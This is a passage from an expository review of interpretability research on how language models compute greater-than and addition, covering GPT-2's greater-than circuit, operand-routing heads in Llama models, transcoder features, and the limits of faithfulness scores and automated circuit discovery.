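- The third most important has no effect for start years from about 10 to 50, and a distinct pattern for the rest.
- The fourth raises late years whatever the start year is.
- The tenth lowers all years when the start year is in roughly the last ten of the century, where few correct answers remain.

The logit lens omits a rescaling step before the output, which could have distorted these patterns. Hanna and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis by patching the neurons and recording how the logits changed. The patterns differed only in size. The researchers also saw neurons combining in this way in the other MLPs, though they studied only MLP 10 closely.

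This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues later described for arithmetic, but the resemblance is weak evidence of narrow rules, because every MLP produces its output by summing over neurons. A clean algorithm could also be spread over many neurons that individually look crude. The test is whether the neurons' activations depend on a common quantity, such as the size of the start year, or each neuron has learned its own set of start years.

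Two later studies looked for simpler units in the same model. Both used transcoders, which are substitute networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output with only a few units, called features, active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained one on MLP 10 and ran it on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The important features received the start year through head a9.h1, as in the original circuit. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Matching that with neurons took many more of them. The three features that varied most between prompts each responded to a range of start years and raised the model's output scores for the years that follow.

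Features like these suggest how the model could compare two years without subtracting one from the other. One feature might respond to start years in the thirties and make end years from 40 on more likely, while another responds to start years in the forties and makes end years from 50 on more likely. With enough overlapping ranges, the features' combined effects would approximate greater-than.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the company Goodfire, describes some much narrower features. The researchers trained a transcoder across all of GPT-2 small's layers and picked out the features that mattered for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and makes answers from 10 to about 30 more likely. Another is active only for start year 11 and makes answers close to 11 more likely, so it looks more like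 a single table entry than a comparison. Other features have no obvious connection to greater-than. One makes even answers more likely when the start year is odd, and another makes multiples of five more likely.

The results of both studies favour many narrow rules, but training a substitute network to use few features at a time may itself encourage narrow features. The transcoder for MLP 10 also didn't recover the model's full performance. Goodfire's researchers chose their features from a single prompt, so it is unsurprising that some respond only to years near 11. They also found that the feature for start year 11 activates in ordinary text before various small numbers, so it may be less specialised than it looks on these prompts.

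### Does the circuit use the order of the numbers?

A general comparison would presumably use some representation of how large the start year is. Hanna and colleagues found a candidate using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the input to MLP 8 along the top two directions for 97 prompts, one for each start year. The points lay along a curve in order of start year.

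The output of a7.h10, a head in the circuit, had the same ordered layout, but the output of a7.h8, a head in the same layer that isn't part of the circuit, didn't. The vectors that GPT-2 assigns to the year tokens before the first layer already had this order, except that 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster. The heads therefore only have to bring the two groups together and move the information to the end of the sentence.

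An ordered layout would be useful for comparing numbers, so Hanna and colleagues tested whether the model uses it. When they ablated the directions that PCA had found, the model's performance hardly changed. They then applied LEACE, which removes from a vector everything that a linear probe could use to read a given quantity, to the start year in the heads' output. This lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

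If the MLPs depended entirely on this information, the model should have done much worse without it. The 17-point fall suggests that they use it to some extent, but the experiments don't identify what produces the rest of the performance. MLPs aren't linear, so they may be able to read the start year in a form that a linear probe misses. It's also possible that the order matters little because the MLPs only need to distinguish one start year from another, as they would if they had memorised a list of later years for each.

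Hanna and colleagues say only that the ordered representation may not fully explain the ability. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious about pictures of neatly arranged numbers inside a model. Such an arrangement can look like the basis of an algorithm even when removing it has little effect.

### Other prompts, right and wrong

Hanna and colleagues next tried the circuit on prompts with different wording. A two-digit number larger than YY is a sensible continuation of each of these:

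- a sentence that gives 17YY as the year in which an event began, and breaks off after the "17" of the year in which it ended
- a sentence about the price range of a luxury good, with $17YY as the lower price, which breaks off after the "17" of the upper one
- the list "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17"

GPT-2 gave larger numbers a higher probability on all three prompts, with a difference of at least 69%. The researchers then ablated every connection outside the original circuit. The circuit alone recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on the first prompt and 88.9% on the second, even though the second isn't about years. On the list of numbers, it recovered only 67.8%. There, MLP 8 also depended on MLP 7, which depended on two more heads. Adding these three components raised recovery to 90.3%.

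On other prompts, GPT-2 relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs, even when the greater-than circuit would have helped. It continued "17YY is smaller than 17" with YY itself every time. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the answer is 05, it often added one instead of two to the last number. In the descending list "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it spread its predictions about evenly above and below YY.

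The circuit also became active when it shouldn't have. For "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be smaller than YY. The same is true of "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", since years BC count down. GPT-2 predicted larger numbers in both cases. The original circuit accounted for more than 90% of this behaviour, and impairing its components improved the model's answers.

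GPT-2 may predict larger numbers by default. The researchers gave it lists of random four-digit numbers with the same first two digits, where any continuation would be reasonable. After short lists, it mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. This preference weakened as the lists grew, and by 20 numbers about half of its predictions were smaller. The greater-than circuit was responsible for this behavior too.

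These misfires are evidence about what triggers the circuit. GPT-2 seems to respond to a familiar arrangement of numbers without properly processing words such as "ended" and "BC". The misfires are weaker evidence about how the circuit compares numbers once it is active, because a sound comparison algorithm and a table of later years would give the same wrong answers if triggered in the wrong context.

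The successful transfers have a similar limit. They change the words around the numbers, but the numbers are still two-digit tokens that appeared many times in GPT-2's training data. With 97 start years and 100 possible answers, there are only 9,700 combinations. The experiment can't include a number that never appeared in training, which would better test whether GPT-2 uses a general procedure.

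### A lookup table or a comparison

Hanna and colleagues leave open how the MLPs compute greater-than, and accept that the circuit could be a lookup table of memorised later years. The circuit's use in several contexts doesn't rule this out, because GPT-2 could have learned to use the same table in all of them.

They see two reasons to doubt that GPT-2 has a general grasp of numerical order. Their experiments didn't show that the ordered representations contribute much to the model's answers, and the model fails at closely related tasks, such as finding a smaller number or an equal one. They also note that they studied one simple task in one small model. Larger models might work differently. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), three models of about a billion parameters answered 99.6% of prompts for this task correctly.

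Hanna and colleagues nevertheless place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. Even if the MLPs only retrieve stored facts, the model has to detect, however imperfectly, that the sentence requires a larger number, then find the right operand and move it to the MLPs that can supply the answer.

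## The addition circuit and how operands reach the answer position

Larger models that can add have a layout much like that of GPT-2's greater-than circuit. For "36 + 59 =", the early layers process 36 and 59 at their own positions, a few attention heads in the middle layers copy them to the equals sign, and the later MLPs at that position produce 95. Researchers have found this layout in several model families, though the stages are much more distinct in some than in others.

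### Separating the operands from the answer

This account of the circuit comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). They studied GPT-J (six billion parameters), Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B, and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. The questions covered all four operations, in wordings such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", and each prompt began with two worked examples. GPT-J answered 67.8% of the questions correctly.

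The researchers patched the output of each attention layer and MLP, one token position at a time, from one question into another with different operands. They scored each patch with the proportional measure that Nikankin and colleagues later used. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the largest effects came from the first MLP at each operand's position and, at the last position, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

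Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment using pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to separate components that hold the operands from those that hold only the answer.

In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs when the answers differed, and 4.4% when they were the same. In the other three models, the share fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. The same attention layers had the largest effects in both experiments, as we would expect if attention carries the operands.

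Among the late MLPs, those in layers 14 to 18 apparently still work with the operands, while those in layers 19 and 20 work with the result. Layers 19 and 20 mattered most when activations were patched in from a sum with a different answer, and layers 14 to 18 mattered most when the answer was the same. Patching in activations from a sum with the same answer was also more likely to correct a wrong answer at layers 19 and 20, and more likely to spoil a right one around layers 14 and 15.

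The proportional measure exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because the patched-in answer can rise from a tiny probability only when the two answers differ. Stolfo and colleagues reduced this exaggeration by taking logarithms and comparing shares. A second measure, based on log probabilities, identified the same places in the network.

They also kept the operands and changed the operation, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product. Information about the operation took the same route, from early MLPs at the operation's position, through attention, to late MLPs at the last position.

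Two control tasks tested whether the late MLPs are important for all answers or only for arithmetic. In the first, GPT-J had to repeat a number from the prompt, as in "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs' share was only 8.7%, although the answer was again a number. The second used factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of. There the late MLPs' share was 4.2%, and early MLPs at the position of the subject ("Paris") had the largest effect.

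Problems with three operands gave a further check, because Pythia 2.8B solved only 0.9% of them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 39.7% and the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%, so these MLPs became more important as the model learned the task.

### A few heads carry the operands

Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers, so they couldn't tell which heads move the numbers. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested the heads one by one in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They used path patching with pairs of prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and "42 nothing 34 is equal to", where the second prompt keeps the numbers but removes the calculation.

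A head that copies the 42 forward in every sentence would not show up in this contrast, so the heads that do show up must respond in some way to the request for a calculation.

Fewer than 5% of the heads had a notable effect, most of them in layers 12 to 17. Patching the most prominent one, head 22 in layer 12, lowered the correct answer's logit by 14%. This head and head 11 in layer 13 attend mainly to the operands, while others attend to the operator, whether a symbol or a word like "plus". Addition and subtraction use almost the same heads. MLPs after layer 17 had a much larger direct effect on the answer than those up to layer 16, which had almost none. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern.

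When Zhang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the key heads with averages, accuracy fell by about 70%. Removing randomly chosen heads changed it by at most about 2%. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, removing the key heads cut accuracy from 34.7% to 11.8%. The damage was fairly specific to calculation, since the model's score on humanities questions fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%.

The researchers then trained 32 of the model's 1,024 heads on math problems. This raised accuracy on SVAMP to 55.8%, compared with 50.3% when they trained the whole model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, training only the heads raised accuracy from 14.6% to 27.4%, while training the whole model raised it to 24.6%. Training the whole model also lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 5.5 points, while training only the heads did not lower it.

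That result is useful for improving a model with little compute, but it is weaker evidence about the addition circuit than the removal experiment. Word problems also require reading, so the gains may not come from better addition. Training these 32 heads beat full training, but training a different 32 might have worked just as well.

### Restricting when the operands can move

Patching and removal identify the components that matter, but they don't show how little communication between tokens a model can manage with. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, answered this by progressively forbidding Llama-3-8B to move information. Their main task was sums of three numbers, such as "36 + 59 + 12 =", with operands from 0 to 100. They restricted the model in three steps:

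1. In the early layers, no token may learn the value of any other operand. The researchers replace the state at, say, the position of the 59 with its average over many prompts that have 59 there but other numbers elsewhere. The average still contains the 59 and the fact that it is part of a sum, but nothing about the 36.
2. After that, only the last position may attend to other tokens. Each of the others may attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text, which the model can't do without.
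3. After a few more layers, the last position may no longer attend to the operands either, and must finish the calculation with what it has.

Accuracy stayed high when the first restriction covered the first 15 of the model's 32 layers (0 to 14), but collapsed when the researchers extended it to layer 15. The second restriction made no difference. For the third, the last position needed access to the operands in only two layers, 15 and 16. With all three restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it could solve without them. Mamidanna and colleagues call this share faithfulness. It counts correct answers and subtracts no baseline, unlike the faithfulness formula that Nikankin and colleagues use.

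The same restrictions kept 98.7% of correct answers for subtraction with two operands, 88.7% for division, 85.4% for addition and 71.0% for multiplication. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share for multiplication fell to 50.3%, so the layout describes some operations much better than others.

The restrictions might have forced the model to solve the sums in an unusual way, so the researchers also tested the unrestricted model. When they prevented the last position from attending to other tokens in layer 15 alone, performance fell sharply on every task. Doing the same in layer 16 affected all but two tasks. With 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers removed, the model still solved 98.8% of the three-number sums. Among the important heads, head 21 in layer 16 attends to the first operand, and heads 13 and 3 in layer 15 attend to the second and third, respectively.

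*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found almost the same boundary using a cruder method on three-digit addition. Setting attention output to zero in every layer from 17 onwards left accuracy essentially unchanged, but starting at layer 16 or earlier made it collapse.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that accuracy stays at 100% when either of two heads above that boundary, in layers 26 and 28, is removed. These heads looked important at first because the logit lens often decodes their output to the correct answer. They attend mostly to the opening marker and probably repeat an answer that the MLPs have already produced.

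Attention in the earliest layers seems to give a token information about what kind of problem it belongs to, while the values of the other operands can come later. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating attention in layer 0 alone made LLaMA 3.2-3B answer 95.7% of prompts incorrectly. This seems to contradict the idea that tokens don't need information from one another until the middle of the network, but Mamidanna and colleagues' averages keep whatever early attention contributes on every prompt of the same form. When they cut the tokens off completely, for instance by letting each one attend only to itself and the opening marker, the model got nothing right.

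A model can do all the adding for 36 + 59 + 12 at the last position. The restrictions prevent it from adding 36 and 59 at the position of the 59 and passing 95 forward, because that position never has access to the 36, yet the restricted model loses almost no accuracy. The model may still compute 95 at the last position before it reaches 107. In the experiments on LLaMA 3.2-3B, the result of an intermediate step became the top token in the logit lens on 63.6% of prompts, always after an MLP and only from layer 16 on.

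### Where the restricted model fails

The same two-number problems can come in many wordings. The unrestricted Llama-3-8B solves nearly all of them, but the restricted version copes only with some:

| Form of the prompt | Unrestricted accuracy, addition | Correct answers kept, addition | Correct answers kept, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols ("A + B =") | 96.2% | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| Statement ("The sum of A and B is") | 100% | 100% | 100% |
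| Question ("What is the sum of A and B?") | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction ("If you add A to B, you will get") | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem about cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Python code | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand word problems and code. Some of these components might link variables to their values. The model has to do this for the Python prompt, which assigns the two numbers to variables a and b and then asks for a + b. If it does so by moving each value to a later mention of the variable, the restrictions block the step. The late MLPs may well add the numbers in the usual way once they have them, but the experiment can't show this.

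The layout is also less clear in older models. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the operands had to start moving earlier, after 9 layers, and needed 7 or 8 layers to arrive. Even then, the restricted models kept only 62.0% and 64.7% of their correct additions. Both models add poorly, with accuracies below 60%, so these results may reflect a less consistent method as well as slower transfer.

### Numerals, number words and spelling out

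If the late MLPs perform the calculation, it shouldn't matter much whether the prompt contains "7" or "seven". Stolfo and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-J. With number words, the late MLPs accounted for 27.8% of the effect when the answers differed and 4.5% when they were the same, a smaller contrast than with numerals.

Kisako and colleagues tested this in five newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of several tasks, keeping the top 2.5% of connections. These tasks included calculating an expression in numerals, such as "2 * 12 + 3", calculating it in number words, and writing it out as "two times twelve plus three" without working out the answer.

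The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap was low for most pairs of tasks but relatively high for the two calculation tasks. The circuit for spelling out expressions in words had little in common with the circuits for calculating, even though the expressions were identical. It overlapped more with the circuit for the reverse task, turning words back into numerals.

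They also ran each task with another task's circuit, patching all connections outside that circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. The first four columns of figures give the faithfulness of different circuits on the numeral calculation task, and the last gives the numeral circuit's faithfulness on the spelling-out task.

| Model | Numeral circuit | Number-word circuit | Spelling-out circuit | Subject–verb agreement circuit | Numeral circuit, on spelling out |
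|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the number-word circuit does almost as well on numerals as the numeral circuit. Gemma is an exception, but it solves only 41.2% of the number-word problems, so its number-word circuit may be unreliable.

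Calculating and spelling out are less cleanly separated. Spelling-out circuits score at least 0.92 on their own task, far above the numeral circuits. On calculation, the spelling-out circuits still score between 0.41 and 0.52 in the Llama and Qwen models, well above a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are". This is probably partly because the main test scores only the first token of the answer. To begin spelling out "2 * 12 + 3", a model only has to say "two", so the circuit must bring the first operand to the last position, as an addition circuit must. But when Kisako and colleagues rescored four of the tasks on complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the results for spelling out were broadly similar.

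Fixing every circuit at 2.5% of the connections also affects the results. Spelling out is easy and may need fewer connections. When the researchers instead kept the smallest circuit in Qwen3-8B with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling-out circuits did worse on other tasks. Calculation clearly needs more connections, since even the numeral circuits recover only about 0.6 of the behaviour they were chosen for.

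### What the late MLPs might be doing

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes cases where the operands reach the last position but the model still doesn't produce the correct result. The late MLPs have to produce the sum from the operands, and the experiments that show their role are compatible with a stored table of sums, a general procedure or a large set of narrow rules.

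Zhang and colleagues traced one example, the prompt "4 + 3 =" in LLaMA2-7B, by comparing what each MLP adds to the residual stream with the output vectors for the number tokens. The closest matches were 3 and 4 at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1 at layers 20 and 21, and then 7 from layer 22 on. The neighbouring numbers 6 and 8 also ranked high at layer 23 but lower after that. The researchers suggest that the model first gets close to the answer and then refines it.

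A single sum can't show which mechanism a model uses, because several would estimate the answer's size before settling its last digit. An algorithm might work in that order, and so would a collection of narrow rules if the rules about size acted in earlier layers than the rules about the last digit.

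## What a high faithfulness score does and does not show

A diagram of an addition circuit, with its few attention heads and late MLPs, suggests three claims, but a high faithfulness score supports only the first. The sufficiency claim is that these parts can produce the behaviour on the tested prompts without the rest of the model. The uniqueness claim is that no other set of parts could. The procedure claim is that researchers know what calculation the parts carry out.

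The greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is a good example, because there is some evidence on each claim:

| Claim | Experiments that bear on it | Results for greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupt everything outside the circuit | The model keeps about 89% of its probability difference |
| Uniqueness | Corrupt only the circuit; try other circuits; remove parts of the circuit | The score falls to −36.6%; circuits that share no heads or no MLPs with the original do very badly; about half of the connections can go |
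| Procedure | Study the neurons; remove a quantity that the circuit might use | Neurons approximate the comparison only as a group; removing readable start-year information lowers the score from 81.7% to 64.7% |

Hanna and colleagues conclude from the −36.6% that the circuit is necessary. The circuit as a whole may be necessary, but not every connection in it is, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half of them. The test also put the rest of the model at a disadvantage, because the corrupted circuit was still active and raised the scores of years that were too early, which the other components had to counteract. Those components might do better if researchers replaced the circuit's output with an average.

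A high faithfulness score can't show which procedure a circuit uses, because the test leaves the components inside the circuit as they are. If MLP 10 compared years by a general rule, replacing it with a lookup table that gave the same output for every test input wouldn't change the score. Hanna and colleagues could therefore report a faithful circuit and still accept that it might be a lookup table.

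The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows the same gap for arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. The EAP-IG circuits matched the full model almost perfectly, but swapping the supposed carry features produced the predicted answer at most 65% of the time. This result only partly supports one obvious idea about how the circuits work.

Faithfulness is still worth having. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue that it justifies studying a circuit instead of the whole model, because an unfaithful circuit could lead researchers to explain something the model doesn't do. A faithful circuit also narrows the search. In GPT-2 small, researchers used one to narrow their search to a few late MLPs, which made it practical to examine neurons.

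### Greater-than as a test for automated searches

Hanna and colleagues found their circuit by hand, and developers of automated methods soon used it to check their own results. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it cuts the incoming connections one at a time by replacing what they carry with values from a corrupted prompt. If a cut makes the result worse by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays cut while ACDC tests the next one.

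Researchers usually measure the damage with KL divergence. It is zero when the circuit and the full model give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions become more different.

For greater-than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they included all five types of component in it. But the manual circuit has 262 connections in the version that Conmy and colleagues used, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, therefore overstates the result when it says that ACDC rediscovered the "complete" circuit.

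Even the count of 262 connections depended partly on which ones Conmy and colleagues chose to include. In the original circuit, all the earlier layers can influence where the middle heads attend. Those connections would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they kept only the ones from early MLPs.

They also tested how well ACDC and two older methods could tell the manual circuit's connections from all the others. One older method, subnetwork probing, uses training to learn which components it can switch off. The other, head importance scoring, estimates each component's importance from gradients. Each method's score is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots correct finds against false alarms as the circuit grows. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would normally score about 0.5.

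| Method | Measure it uses | AUC with values from corrupted prompts | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| ACDC | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.491 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL divergence | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Subnetwork probing | Probability difference | 0.812 | 0.639 |
| Head importance scoring | KL divergence | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Head importance scoring | Probability difference | 0.706 | 0.706 |

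With values from corrupted prompts, ACDC was the best method or the worst, depending on the measure. A circuit can score higher than the full model on probability difference by leaving out components that work against the right answer, whereas any departure from the full model's predictions worsens its score on KL divergence. ACDC's best-known result on this task, the circuit with 68 connections, came from a run that used probability difference at one particular threshold, a setting that did poorly across thresholds.

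Syed and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to test edge attribution patching (EAP) on greater-than and two other tasks. On average, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC, although ACDC with KL divergence did better on one of the three tasks.

EAP's success was surprising because it only estimates the effects that patching measures directly. On a task about Python documentation, the estimates were only weakly related to the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and about twice as large. If EAP can match a manual circuit better than ACDC does, even with such rough estimates, the match may not be a very precise test. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect, and Conmy and colleagues warn that their reference circuits probably contain superfluous connections and lack some important ones.

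A search might also find a circuit where none exists. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running the three methods on models with scrambled weights, using a task about repeated text. All three did much better on the trained model, but the two older methods could still improve their scores on the scrambled models, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros.

These greater-than results rank methods from 2023 and earlier on a small model from 2019, and researchers have since moved on to better methods and larger models. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that, on the greater-than task, small circuits from EAP-IG scored about 0.1 higher on faithfulness than those from plain EAP. Kisako and colleagues have used EAP-IG on arithmetic in models with up to eight billion parameters. The old results still show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

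### Many circuits for one behaviour

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov object to using overlap with a manual circuit as the test at all. They found that EAP's circuits could share most of their components with a manual circuit and still not be faithful. Leaving out a single connection can make a circuit unfaithful. In GPT-2 small, for example, the connection from the input to MLP 0 is often crucial. On a subject-verb agreement task, plain EAP ranked this connection too low, and EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections.

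Overlap is also an unreliable sign that two tasks use the same mechanism. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov calculated it in the same way as Kisako and colleagues, but for components instead of connections. The circuits for continuing a price range and for continuing an increasing list of years had an overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a similar overlap of 0.58. On a scale where 1 is the score of a task's own circuit, the category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories.

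When components duplicate each other, more than one circuit can be faithful. Suppose two heads both move the 36 in "36 + 59 =" to the equals sign, and either alone is enough. When ACDC cuts the connection from head A, the output doesn't change, because head B still supplies the number, so ACDC leaves A out. When it next cuts the connection from B, the model gets the answer wrong, so B stays. If ACDC had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Both circuits are faithful, but each leaves out a head that the full model uses. Conmy and colleagues found, on one task, that the order in which ACDC tested connections affected its results.

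Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov accept that many circuits may be equally faithful, but they expect far fewer to also be complete, with no important component missing, even one that works against the right answer. One test of completeness is to damage the same randomly chosen components in the circuit and the full model and see whether the two still behave alike. In the example above, removing head B would ruin a circuit that lacks head A but not the full model. The test takes a lot of computation, and it is unclear which random damage makes sense. Hanna and colleagues would like to prove that EAP-IG's circuits are complete, but have not done so.

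The versions of the greater-than circuit differ in how many connections they include, but they share the same route from the start year through the heads to the late MLPs. The 68 connections that ACDC kept all lie within the manual circuit, and so do those that remained after Shi and colleagues removed about half. Hanna and colleagues' tests of other circuits also suggest that the route matters, since circuits that broke it performed very badly. The evidence for the general route is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact list of connections.

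### One circuit, several scores

A faithfulness score can change a lot even when the circuit stays the same. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compare seven earlier studies, including the one on greater-than, and find that no two tested their components in exactly the same way. The studies differed in the size of the units they tested, whether they altered components or connections, what replacement values they used, which token positions they altered, the direction of the replacement, and whether they altered the circuit or the rest of the model.

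Miller and colleagues then retested three published circuits. None was for arithmetic, but the same choices come up there. Their main example is the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Its original score was 87%:

- When they ablated connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%.
- When they used values from corrupted prompts instead of averages, the score fell.
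- When they ablated the rest of the model at every token position, and not only at the positions the circuit specifies, the score also fell.
- When they calculated the averages from more prompts, the score rose.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average the results before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on "36 + 59 =" and 0.5 on "41 + 22 =", while the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each sum, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores for the name circuit when they averaged the individual percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

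The faithfulness score of about 89% for greater-than is also a ratio of two averages. The full model's probability difference had a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points across prompts. A circuit could get 89% by matching the model closely on every start year, or by scoring too high on some and too low on others.

How scores are presented can also make a circuit look more faithful. In their charts, Kisako and colleagues divide each circuit's score on a task by the score of the task's own circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression has a faithfulness of 0.41 on calculation, and the calculation circuit has 0.58. The chart therefore shows 0.41 / 0.58, or about 0.71. This scaling is reasonable for comparing circuits, but a reader could easily think the spelling-out circuit recovers 71% of the model's performance. Kisako and colleagues also give the unscaled scores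 and warn that readers need them to interpret the charts.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. Its weights come from a known program, so its workings are known. One of its connections carries useful information only about each character's position. Setting that connection's values to zero destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing them with values from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Each circuit is correct for the ablation used to test it. Once the reference circuit matched the type of ablation, all three search methods that Conmy and colleagues had compared recovered it perfectly.

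Mean ablation keeps whatever the addition prompts have in common, so the resulting circuit shows how the model produces 95 rather than another number. It may leave out the components that determine that the answer should be a number at all. A circuit found with zero ablation would be more likely to include those components. Neither circuit should be called *the* addition circuit without a description of the test.

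Some conclusions from circuits hold despite this sensitivity. In Qwen3-8B, Kisako and colleagues found a broad separation between arithmetic and purely linguistic tasks. The separation remained when they doubled the size of the circuits and when they set the size by faithfulness instead. A finding that holds under such changes is more convincing than a single high score.

### From a faithful circuit to a procedure

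A circuit can help researchers test ideas about a model's procedure if they use it to make a prediction. Kisako and colleagues gave models the prompt "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is", for which the correct completion is "2 * 5". A model that evaluates expressions step by step has to identify that term before it can calculate, so its calculation circuit should also be useful for this question. But neither task's circuit could fully handle the other task.

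The researchers suggest that the models may work on several terms at once, perhaps using memorised answers or a bag of heuristics, but the evidence for this is weak. The two tasks also require different kinds of output, which could lead to different circuits even if the model did identify 2 * 5 as a step towards 16.

Researchers can make clearer predictions by intervening on the circuit itself. Impairing the greater-than circuit improved GPT-2's answers when a sentence gave the end year first. This confirms what the circuit contributes to the output. To learn how the circuit compares the years, researchers have to alter something inside it, such as a carry or the size of a number, and predict the specific answer that should result.

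A reader shown a neat arithmetic circuit can ask:

- Which sums did the researchers test, and did they leave out those the model gets wrong?
- What did they put in place of the rest of the model, and did they ablate connections if the diagram shows connections?
- Is the score relative to the full model or to another circuit, and how much does it vary between sums?
- How well does a random circuit of the same size do?
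- Can the model still answer without the circuit, and does another search find the same route?
- Has anyone changed an intermediate quantity, such as the carry, and correctly predicted the new answer?

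## Opening the addition circuit down to single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the late MLPs to find out what these layers do with the operands. They found that a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the MLPs' contribution to the answer, and that most of those neurons respond to simple numerical patterns, such as an answer between 150 and 180. They take this as evidence that the model adds using a bag of heuristics.

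### From whole layers to 200 neurons

Two of the four models studied are poor at arithmetic. The table gives each model's accuracy and the first layer at which the finished answer is readable at the equals sign.

| Model | Layers | Answer readable from | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | Layer 16 | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 80 | Layer 39 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
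| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | Layer 14 | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 28 | Layer 17 | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The high division scores of Pythia and GPT-J are misleading. The task is whole-number division, and half of the problems have the answer 0.

In Llama3-8B, the circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. Three heads are used for all four operations. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the equals sign, and the other two are operand heads that Mamidanna and colleagues also identified.

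The researchers trained a linear probe for each layer and token position to find where the answer first appears. Each probe had to pick the correct answer from 1,000 options. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, but this result agrees with the patching experiments, which had already identified the MLPs in these layers as important.

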